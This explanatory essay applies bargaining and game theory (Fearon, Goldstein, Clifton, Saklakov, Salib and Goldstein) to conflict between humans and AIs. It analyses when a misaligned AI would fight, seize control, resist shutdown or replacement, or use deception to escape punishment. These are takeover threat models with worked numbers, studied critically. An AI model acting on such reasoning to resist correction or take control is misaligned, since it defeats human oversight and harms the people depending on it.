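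Under the outside-option principle, an outside option affects the deal only if the party holding it would actually use it. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this principle against the conventional method and found that it predicted outcomes well by comparison.

Fighting can be an outside option too. The table shows three ways A and B could bargain, again with costs of 0.05 each. In the last column, A makes one final demand and B must accept it or fight.

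| A's chance of winning | A's share under the outside-option principle | A's share if they split the difference | A's share if it makes a final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Every settlement in the table is at least as good for both sides as a fight. Under the outside-option principle, A gets nothing for its first small gain in strength, because a fight is worth less to it than the half it would get anyway until its chance of winning passes 0.55. After that, each extra percentage point of strength brings A an extra percentage point of the prize, and B keeps the full 0.1 that a fight would have wasted. If A can make a final demand, A gets that 0.1 instead, so B's share falls from 0.15 to 0.05 even though A is no stronger.

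People do not follow these rules closely. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied the players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that bargaining would suddenly end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theoretical predictions, although behaviour tended to change in the predicted direction. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and the outcomes were often wasteful.

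Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had subjects earn the payoffs they would receive if no deal was reached. In about a quarter of cases, one person could get more than half the total without a deal, so an equal split would have left that person worse off. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts.

Insisting on an equal split may be good for weaker parties when their opponents share their sense of fairness, but it is dangerous when they don't. If people insisted on half of the total when facing an agent that expected 0.85 of it from a fight, the agent would fight, even though offering it 0.9 would have been better for both sides.

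### How confidence can still cause a fight

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A wins with probability 0.9 if B is weak and 0.6 if B is strong, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

A weak B expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a fight, so it will give up everything if A demands it, assuming that B gives in when the two options are equally good. A strong B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will let A have at most 0.7. A can demand 0.7, which either kind of B accepts, or everything, which only a weak B accepts. A strong B would fight over the second demand, leaving A with an expected 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

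If A thinks B is weak with probability w, demanding everything has an expected value of w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5w. This is more than 0.7 when w is above 0.4.

| Chance that B is weak | Value of demanding everything | Value of demanding 0.7 | A's demand | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Everything | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Everything | 10% |

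A fights B whenever A has demanded everything and B turns out to be strong. Giving A 0.65 would have been better for both sides than fighting, since it would have left A with more than 0.5 and B with more than 0.3. But demanding everything was a reasonable bet, given what A knew.

If A's beliefs are accurate, the chance of a fight jumps from zero to almost 60% as w passes 0.4, where A becomes just confident enough to risk one. The chance then falls as A becomes more confident, because an agent that is almost certain its opponent is weak usually gets everything without fighting.

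The less fighting costs A, the less confident it needs to be before it demands everything. If fighting cost A nothing, it would demand everything once w was above 0.25. If fighting cost it 0.3, w would have to be above about 0.57. Fearon proves a more general version, in which B's cost of fighting can take many values and A can't observe it. When A's own costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

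*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, adds that explaining why one dispute became a war and another did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the middle row of the table, A makes the same demand for the same reasons every time, and whether they fight depends on which kind of B it happens to meet.

### Why B can't simply say that it is strong

B could try to avoid the fight by telling A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing to keep 0.3 instead of nothing, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon shows that in his model, as long as A doesn't choose its demands at random, announcements that have no direct effect on payoffs change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. He gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia but would have had little reason to believe the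 answers.

A signal that takes more effort or risk can work if a weak B would be unwilling to send it. States, for example, build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances, station forces abroad or make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. But a strong B may have reasons to hide its strength, because revealing a secret weapon might let A prepare for it or spoil a surprise attack.

In Goldstein's version of the model, a war destroys part of the prize. If it destroys 20% and the odds are even, each side expects to get 0.4 of the prize by fighting, so any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks this problem would be especially bad between people and AIs.

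He gives several reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. A high score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a probability of winning a war. There has never been a war between people and AIs, and it might be fought over networks and information instead of land. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect AIs at all. AIs can also behave unpredictably in new situations, and nobody can yet see in much detail how they make decisions.

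Goldstein acknowledges that both sides could find the odds hard to judge and still agree on them. But people and AIs might analyse the same evidence differently, and so much uncertainty makes a bluff more likely to work. He also expects people to be overconfident. Someone who believes that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool will put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

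In that case, humanity is the confident side in the example above. People would demand complete obedience from an AI they assumed was weak, and a fight would follow if it turned out to be strong. These are predictions by analogy, and there are no cases yet to test them on. Neither prediction requires the AI to be reckless or to be the stronger party.

### Other ways to miss a settlement

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adds to Fearon's explanations. He calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. He argues informally that agents who maximise expected utility can end up in a costly conflict in only six ways.

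| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| One side has private information and can't or won't disclose it | A demands everything without knowing that B is strong |
| The sides can't commit to a deal | Two prisoners would sign a binding contract to cooperate, but none is available |
| They can't divide the prize or use a lottery | Two countries want the same holy site |
| They settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare because each expects the other to, although together they could catch a stag |
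| They misjudge each other's strategies | Two drivers speed towards each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
| One side fears that the other punishes cooperative agents | An agent refuses to cooperate even conditionally, because it thinks that might bring punishment |

Of the last two entries, Clifton considers misjudgement a central danger but finds it implausible that an agent would punish others for being cooperative.

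The argument that this list is complete starts with agents who have no secrets, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can use a shared lottery. In equilibrium, these agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If no efficient equilibrium exists, the agents must have secrets, or lack such commitments or a usable lottery. The remaining causes are ways that agents can fail to reach a good equilibrium that does exist. The result is not very reassuring for a weak party, whose security level may be close to zero.

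More capable agents might be better at avoiding these problems. An AI could prove its strength or its commitments by letting its opponent inspect a copy of it. If the inspection would reveal a secret weapon, the AI could agree to it only after the opponent had committed not to exploit what it learned. The two could then replace the war with a lottery that had the same odds.

Clifton gives several reasons why this might not happen. Building a more transparent AI could take time, and the AI's rivals might use that time to overtake it. AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can prove anything about themselves. And a very complex agent's willingness to fight might be too hard to verify.

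Better commitments can also cause fights. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a fight over a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.05. A commits to accept no less than 0.94, and B commits to keep at least 0.1. Each demand is reasonable alone, but together they add up to 1.04. If neither side can back down, they fight, although both would have preferred many possible settlements.

Some agents might not regard conflict as costly. Clifton describes pure spite, where an agent wants only to make another worse off, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. He considers these extremes unlikely, but milder versions can narrow the bargaining range. Suppose A has the same 90% chance of winning and conflict still costs each side 0.05, but A values each unit that B loses as much as each unit it gains itself.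 The least A will accept then rises from 0.85 to 0.90, while B still won't give up more than 0.95. In this example, the range closes only if A cares about nothing except B's losses.

An AI could develop spiteful preferences by accident. If developers select AIs for outperforming their rivals, they may end up favoring AIs that hurt a rival even when doing so also hurts themselves. Evolutionary theorists have used a similar mechanism to explain spite in nature. Spite would make fights more likely whether or not the AI was confident of winning, so it is a separate danger from confidence.

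### When the weaker side has almost nothing to bargain with

A will not accept less than p − a, so the most that B can keep is 1 − p + a. This is B's chance of winning plus the harm that fighting would do to A. The harm to B does not appear in the formula, because it gives a selfish A no reason to be generous.

| A's chance of winning | A's cost of fighting | Most that B can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
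| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The most that B can hope for approaches zero as B's ability to resist and A's cost of fighting both approach zero. B may have to accept even less. If B's cost of fighting is greater than its chance of winning, it would rather hand over everything than fight. B is then in nearly the same position as Hume's imagined creatures, who must give up whatever stronger beings want.

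The same number is the most that A can gain by negotiating instead of fighting. In the last row, A expects 0.998 from a fight, and even B's complete surrender is worth only 1. If A would lose more than 0.002 by negotiating, perhaps because of delay or because negotiating would warn people of A's plans, A does better to attack without making any demand. This is true even though some settlements would be better for A than fighting if it could reach them without that loss.

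Goldstein considers only AIs with roughly human levels of power, because much weaker ones pose little risk and much stronger ones make models of strategic conflict pointless. He compares conflict with a much stronger AI to people stepping on ant-hills. A person does not estimate the ants' chance of winning or look for terms they would accept, because the person loses practically nothing in the conflict. Goldstein's argument that war wastes resources therefore applies to AIs in this middle range, and it gives little reason to expect restraint from an AI far above it.

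Even an agent that is certain to win may prefer to settle if fighting would destroy part of what it wants. In Goldstein's model, if A is certain to win but the war destroys 20% of the prize, A expects 0.8 from fighting, so B can still keep up to 0.2 in a settlement. An AI that wanted undamaged factories and power stations might therefore offer good terms to people it could easily defeat, but it would have much less reason to if it could take control quietly and without damage. The premise about settlements fails for many strong agents, but it becomes more plausible as the agent's chance of defeat and its losses from fighting both approach zero.

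### Whether a dictated settlement is cooperation

The bargaining range includes settlements that people would not normally call cooperative. A neighbour who hands over the spring at gunpoint has, in a sense, accepted a deal, since giving up the water is better than getting shot. In one of Fearon's models, A takes some of the territory without making an offer, and B decides whether to fight. If B does nothing, the result counts as peace in the model, although A has acted alone.

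One way to separate the cases is to ask how B would have done if A had left it alone. A neighbour who sells water at a fair price ends up better off than if the farmer had never come, while one who surrenders the spring ends up worse off and agrees only because of a danger the farmer created. By this test, the surrender belongs with seizure, because the threat of force had the same result as using it would have had.

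Fearon's proof therefore gives a reason to expect peace, but not cooperation. A strong AI that prefers settlements to wars might still end up with nearly everything, and people who gave up control to avoid a war would still have lost that control.

A settlement can reflect a large imbalance of power and still leave people better off than they were without the AI. Suppose an AI made the economy twenty times larger and was strong enough to claim 90% of the total. The remaining 10% would give people twice as much as they had before.

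## Why promises fail when power is shifting

A settlement that gives people a tenth of a much larger economy is good for them only if it lasts. The AI that agrees to it may be far stronger a year later, when it could get better terms.

Suppose the farmer and the neighbour are equally strong this summer and could split the spring's water evenly. Next summer the farmer's four grown sons will come home, and the farmer will be able to take nearly all the water. The farmer can promise to keep taking only half, and may mean it, but no sheriff will enforce the promise. If the neighbour expects the farmer to break it, fighting this summer may be the neighbour's best chance of keeping any water.

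Historians call it a preventive war when a side attacks because it expects to become weaker relative to its opponent. Fearon shows that this can happen without a mistake by either side, when both know each other's strength and motives exactly and would like to avoid the losses from fighting.

### When a declining side attacks

Fearon extends his bargaining model to many periods. In each period, A demands a share of some land, and B either accepts or fights. All the land is worth 1 per period, and whoever wins a war keeps it permanently. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of the next period relative to this one. A wins a war with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later period. If they fight, B suffers a one-time loss of c.

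From the second period on, A will demand as much as B would rather give up than fight over. The most that A can do for B before then is to let it have all the land for one period. B does better to attack immediately if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, so holding all the land forever is worth 10. A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and each side would lose 0.5 in a war, equivalent to 0.05 per period. The left side of the condition, 0.31, exceeds the right side, 0.005, so B attacks.

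If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period and 0.05 in each later one, for a total value of 1.45. An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each side, so both would prefer it to a war worth 4.5. But B knows that A could demand 0.95 instead of 0.5 in the second period. A would gain the most from being able to bind itself, because B attacks to avoid facing A's future strength.

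A smaller rise need not cause a war. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.55, A could keep the peace by letting B have 90% of the land in the first period. If it were going to rise above about 0.56, even letting B have all the land in that period would not be enough.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance still rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but in eight equal steps. A can let B have 90% of the land in the first period, 85% in the second, and so on down to 55% in the eighth, before cutting B's share to 5% permanently. This is worth 4.5 to B, the same as fighting at the start, so B has no reason to attack. B ends up as weak as it would have after a sudden shift, but the slower shift gives A time to compensate it.

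Powell finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the sides would save by not fighting. In his version of the preventive war model, the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps those savings. If both sides are very patient, war destroys a share d of the prize, and A's chance of winning is about to rise by g, B attacks when

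g(1 − d) > d

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Smallest rise in A's chance that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 percentage points |
| 10% | 11.1 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 50% | No possible rise is enough |

When war would be very destructive, two sides can stay at peace through a large shift in power. If either side could win quietly and with little damage, a small shift would be enough to cause a fight.

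### Why the rising side usually waits

Fearon argues that a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect that rival to attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded.

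The rising side, by contrast, benefits from waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will not start wars, since peace gives them time to grow. In the example above, A expects 4.5 from fighting now and at least 8.55 if B lets it grow. A misaligned AI that expected to be much stronger next year would have the same reason to wait, and until then its behaviour might look just like real cooperation.

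Monteiro and Debs also note that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, so the prediction can fail. One possible reason, according to Goldstein, is that the rising side may strike first if it expects a preventive attack.

Breaking a promise of peace is most tempting when the attacker has an advantage. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can trust the other to keep it. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because the one who is shot won't be alive to retaliate.

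Suppose A would win 60% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if B did, and each would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting. Each side then needs at least 55% of the prize to hold back. Together they need 110%, so no division can restrain both. If an AI could disable its operators before they noticed, and the operators could shut it down with one command, both sides would have a large advantage from moving first.

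Scholars disagree about how often wars start for preventive reasons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks their fear was not the only cause of the war, though it made them more willing to risk one.

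### Rapid gains in AI capability

Goldstein thinks the problem would be unusually severe between people and AIs, because AIs may gain power faster than any state has. He gives three reasons.

- Scaling laws: language models become more accurate in a predictable way as developers use more data and computing power, and developers have commercial reasons to keep adding both.
- Emergent capabilities: some abilities appear suddenly, so that a larger model can do tasks that smaller ones could not do at all.
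- Recursive self-improvement: AIs that help to build better AIs could make each improvement arrive sooner than the last.

He worries most about sudden jumps, which leave no time for gradual compensation like the eight-step bargain above. States have reacted strongly to them. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

The weak point in this argument is the step from capability to power. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and emergent abilities are jumps in benchmark scores. As Goldstein admits, those scores don't convert into odds of winning a war. A model might improve greatly at mathematics without becoming any harder to shut down. Recursive self-improvement is more worrying because it could improve every relevant skill at once, but it is the most speculative of the three.

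It is also unclear whether a particular AI is a rising or a declining power. Goldstein mostly treats AIs as one rising power. But if a company plans to replace an AI next year with a stronger one that has different goals, the current AI is in the declining neighbour's position. It expects to lose all its influence, so its best chance to act alone may be now, even if the odds are poor.

Some concessions themselves shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Goldstein expects a similar problem in negotiations over whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off-switch. Letting an AI improve itself a little makes it a little stronger in the next negotiation, and an AI that accepts an off-switch gives up much of its ability to resist.

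Fearon adds that a concession of this kind leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds. Computing power can be divided into small amounts, so people could hand it over gradually. An off-switch is harder to divide, because it either works or it doesn't.

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AIs from improving AIs. Fearon's model supports this, since a rising side can gain by limiting its own strength if that prevents an attack. But such a limit is also a promise about the future, and someone has to enforce it against developers who would profit from breaking it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that states face the same commitment problem with each other when one is close to building a superintelligence.

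### When an AI would confront the people who can shut it down

In the January 2026 preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to keep working under people who might shut it down. In the model, the AI earns a reward r in each period it runs. While people are in charge, they have a probability q of shutting it down permanently in each period.

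The AI can cooperate forever or confront people at once. Confronting them costs it C and that period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. With discount factor δ, the two choices are worth

cooperating: r / (1 − δ(1 − q))

confronting: −C + δr / (1 − δ)

In the cooperation formula, 1 − q is the chance of surviving each period, so a risk of shutdown has the same effect as caring less about the future.

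In Saklakov's main example, δ is 0.99 and the shutdown risk is 1% per period. Cooperating is worth 50.25 periods' reward to the AI, and control is worth 99 before subtracting what the AI loses by confronting people. The AI gains from confrontation if it loses less than 48.75 periods' reward that way. The table adds two of Saklakov's other cases and two more that follow from the same formulas.

| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per period | Value of cooperating | Value of control before costs | Highest cost worth paying |
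|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

Saklakov concludes that misaligned AIs will almost always have an incentive to confront people. He relies partly on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in a broad class of environments, the best policy for most goals avoids shutdown. But an AI can want to avoid shutdown without being willing to accept the losses a takeover would involve. The AI in the last row also prefers to keep running, but it does better by cooperating because it cares too little about later periods to give up its reward in this one.

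In this model, patience makes confrontation more attractive, although it can favour restraint when others are able to punish the agent later.

Saklakov also lets people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. He claims that if the AI loses nothing overall by confronting people, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists. It would attack anyone who trusted it, so people who understood its incentives would shut it down.

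"Loses nothing" refers to the comparison between the two values, not to C being zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 1%, an AI would do slightly better by cooperating (9.17) than by taking over (9), even if C were zero. If the two values were equal, the AI would gain nothing by switching, so trust and cooperation would still be a Nash equilibrium by the usual definition, though a fragile one.

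### What the model leaves out

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p and that people shut the AI down if it fails. In the main example, confronting people is then worth 99p − C, which is more than 50.25 only if

p > (50.25 + C) / 99

With a 1% risk of shutdown lowering the value of cooperation, the AI's success threshold for fighting is about 0.51 if trying means giving up no reward, and about 0.61 if it means giving up 10 periods' reward. The model assumes the AI is completely confident of winning, so its readiness to fight is little evidence of what an AI that might lose would do.

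The shutdown risk, q, is also fixed, and this matters more. If q is zero, cooperating is worth r / (1 − δ), which always exceeds the value of confronting by C plus one period's reward. In this model, a credible promise not to shut the AI down would therefore remove its motive to take over, and so the whole conflict.

This also undermines the claim about equilibrium. When people choose to trust the AI, they are choosing not to shut it down, but Saklakov still calculates the AI's incentive as if the risk of shutdown were unchanged. If trust lowered that risk to zero, the AI would prefer to cooperate with people who trusted it, and they would have no reason to shut it down. Peace would then be an equilibrium even with the values in his main example. Saklakov acknowledges that the AI's incentive could change with people's plans, but he keeps it fixed.

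A promise can work even if the AI isn't certain that people will keep it. Suppose the AI would lose 10 periods' reward by taking over, and the shutdown risk will be zero if people keep their promise and 1% per period if they don't. The AI cooperates if it thinks they are at least 78% likely to keep it.

But control gives this AI only safety, since it earns the same reward whoever is in charge. Suppose control also raised the AI's reward by half by letting it use more computers. Even with no risk of shutdown, control would then be worth 148.5 periods' reward before costs, compared with 100 for cooperation. The AI would confront people for any cost below 48.5, almost the same limit as in the original example. A promise not to shut an AI down therefore removes its motive for confrontation if it only wants to continue, but not if it wants more than people will give it.

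The promise is also hard to make credible. As long as people keep a working off-switch, they can always break it. Removing the switch would let the AI believe them, but they would lose their main protection against an AI whose goals they may have misjudged.

### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reject a legal right for AIs not to be shut down for similar reasons. They argue that people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. A company would also have a strong incentive to violate it. For example, an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, and the two can't both have the same job.

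Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which people and a moderately powerful AI each choose whether to attack the other. Each pair of payoffs lists people's payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help much, because it already expects people to shut it down.

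They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often have goals that conflict with people's. An AI could then agree, for example, to provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

These rights would not make a peace treaty enforceable, because a side destroyed in breach of the treaty could not sue. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many ordinary trades. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and an attack would prevent all future trades.

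Suppose (with invented numbers) that trade is worth 300 a year to each side and that both have a discount factor of 0.9. All future trade is then worth 3,000 to each side, so mutual peace is worth 6,000. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, so neither side gains by doing it.

But if one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking too, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Both peace and war are now equilibria. With these numbers, each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be peaceful. Trade gives the two sides a reason to trust each other, but they could still fight if neither believed the other trusted it.

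The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could for longer than many expect, because even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by leaving some work to them and concentrating on its most valuable tasks.

### A deal needs someone to enforce it

A court can make a company pay its debts because the state behind the court is stronger than the company. It could also hold an AI to its contracts while the AI was weaker than the state. If the AI became stronger, it would keep them only while that suited it. The AI, in turn, could rely on its own property rights only while people obeyed their courts or it could defend what it owned.

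Small trades reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the AI delivers a medicine on Monday and gets its computing power on Tuesday, neither side has to trust the other for long or risk more than one delivery. But the arrangement's safety still depends on future trades, and the AI will keep trading only if it expects those trades to be worth more than what it could take.

Paying an AI in computing power can also shift power, since the AI could use the computers to become more capable or to run more copies of itself. This is a little like paying a rival state in strategic territory, so the form of payment matters as well as the amount. Small payments might each be safe but still add up to a large shift in power.

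Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and consider adding legal duties for AIs. Their case, like Goldstein's account of war, is strongest for moderately powerful AIs.

Proposals for deals with misaligned AIs face the same difficulty. Under Forethought's 2026 plan to pay risk-averse AIs, an AI that accepts a wage this year is not bound to cooperate next year, when it may be more confident that a takeover would succeed than that it would be paid.

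This is another reason to make deals early, as Forethought advises. Once an AI has revealed its real goals, its developers can use that information even if the AI would refuse to reveal it a year later. But the AI then has to trust them to keep their side of the deal. Redwood Research's idea of giving an AI the high score it wants would let them deliver part of the reward immediately. They could also promise a larger reward later if they were still in control. If the AI believed that promise, it would have a reason to help them stay in control.

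### Could AIs make better promises?

People find it hard to prove what they will do next year. This might be easier for an AI because it is a computer program, and Clifton suggests two methods that people don't have.

In the land example, A could let B inspect a copy of A. If B could confirm that the copy would keep to an equal split even after becoming stronger, waiting would be worth 5 to B instead of 1.45, and B would no longer have a reason to attack. B would also need to know that the copy matched the AI in use, and that A could not later rewrite itself or build another system not bound by the promise.

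Two AIs could also build a successor together and give it the goal of carrying out their treaty. If both handed it their resources, neither could later break the agreement. They would still need to check the successor's goals and make the transfer without leaving either of them exposed halfway through.

Both methods would be harder to use between AIs and people. Developers can copy a model, but a copy would prove little to them while they can't see how it makes decisions. The AI, in turn, can't inspect a copy of a government. To build a successor jointly, people would have to give an AI a chosen goal and confirm that it had adopted that goal. If they could do that reliably, they would have solved much of the alignment problem and would have less need for a treaty.

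Clifton thinks even AIs might have trouble with both methods at first, because they could start a conflict or fall behind a rival before the methods were ready. The methods for keeping promises might therefore not be ready until after the period of rapid growth in which AIs and people would need them most.

More reliable commitments would not always help the weaker side. An AI that could prove it would keep a promise could also prove it would carry out a threat, and Clifton warns that this might encourage agents to make more threats. He suggests that agents agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash, before acting on them. Someone would have to design that procedure before the agents committed to incompatible demands.

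## What a weaker party can still withhold or punish

Even when no court can enforce a promise, each side may keep it for fear of losing future trade or help. The argument for acting alone therefore depends on its fifth premise, that nobody can later punish the agent or withhold what it needs.

Game theorists study such threats with repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can react to what happened before.

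### How much patience a threat requires

Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma every period. Each period, a player gets T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, and P = 1 while being punished. The simplest punishment strategy, grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever.

Against a grim-trigger partner, an agent that always cooperates gets R in every period, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total, where δ is its discount factor. An agent that defects gets T once and P in every period after that. Cooperating is at least as good when

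R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the agent needs a discount factor of at least 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows what happens as punishment becomes milder.

| Payoff under punishment (P) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | No discount factor is enough |

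When P is 2.8, an agent that loses all future cooperation loses 0.2 per period, so only a very patient agent would give up a gain of 2 today to avoid that. When P is 3, the agent loses nothing from punishment.

An agent's security level, the minimum payoff it can guarantee itself, is the lowest anyone can keep P. This level is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per period. P can be higher if the others are unwilling to punish as hard as they could.

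A strong agent's security level may be nearly as high as its reward for cooperating. A farmer who owns a tractor and has four grown sons to bring in the harvest loses little when the neighbours stop helping. If the neighbours still depend on the farmer, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to keep them cooperating, but the farmer needs one of 0.91.

The formula also assumes that the others notice a defection at once. If they take two periods to notice, the agent collects 5 twice, and the original requirement rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. With ten periods, it rises to about 0.93. An AI that is good at deception could therefore weaken the threat of punishment without being stronger in any other way.

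### Cooperation between unequal players

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out how unequal players can be before this kind of cooperation breaks down. In their game, each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, and the players then split the pot equally. The group gains from every contribution, but the contributor gets back less than they put in.

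Suppose two players have a combined income of 100 tokens per round and a productivity of 1.6 each. If both contribute everything, the pot grows to 160 and each gets 80. That is much better than keeping an income of 50 but worse than keeping an income of 90, so the other player can't persuade someone with 90 to contribute everything by threatening to stop contributing. With these productivities, full cooperation is impossible once one player has at least 80% of the income.

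Hauser and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind exists in a wide class of such games. The limit is higher when the richer player is also the more productive one. If their productivity is 1.9 and the other player's is 1.3, the richer player loses only 0.05 of each token contributed, and the limit rises to about 93%. Some inequality can even help cooperation. With those productivities, it is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 69% of the income, because the less productive player then has less to gain by holding back.

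To test the theory, the researchers recruited 436 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 203 pairs finished the game. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round after the 20th and after each later one. The last column below applies the repeated-game condition to whichever player has more reason to defect.

| Treatment | Incomes | Productivities | Discount factor needed for full cooperation |
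|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player is richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Less productive player is richer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | No discount factor is enough |

Pairs in which the more productive player was richer earned the largest surplus of all five groups. Most richer players in these pairs gave the same percentage of their income as their partners, which meant giving three times as many tokens. When the less productive player was richer, cooperation quickly broke down. The richer players in those pairs often matched only the number of tokens their partners gave.

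These results fit the theory well, but no player had more than 75% of the income, so only the proof and computer simulations support the claim about extreme inequality. Moderate inequality also did some harm in other experiments. Suchon and Théroude (2025) pooled data from 24 published experiments of this type and found that inequality lowers total contributions and that the rich give a smaller share of what they have.

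Going by these experiments, a very productive AI could gain from cooperating with people even if it controlled most of the resources, but probably not if it controlled nearly all of them. However, the players could not take each other's income, which a dominant agent might try first.

### Sanctions and escape

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson considers four situations, starting with one in which people are still strong enough to punish theft.

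Even then, the threat works only if people would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it keep the zinc. Suppose they would lose 50 from the theft. If they would lose only 20 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they would do so, and the AI would buy the zinc because it expected this. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on the AI's electricity or computing power, or the loss of a bond it had posted for good behaviour. A harsher punishment doesn't help if people would be unwilling to impose it.

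Some thefts will be too small to be worth punishing. Thompson accepts this because societies already tolerate some crime rather than pay for perfect enforcement. But the AI he describes chooses only once. An AI that could keep stealing might take a little at a time, and people would have to punish early thefts that weren't worth punishing on their own to discourage later ones.

In Thompson's second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the areas around it. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area if the local AI takes too much. The local AI may therefore "skim", taking little enough that people stay, in what Thompson calls a "market for theft".

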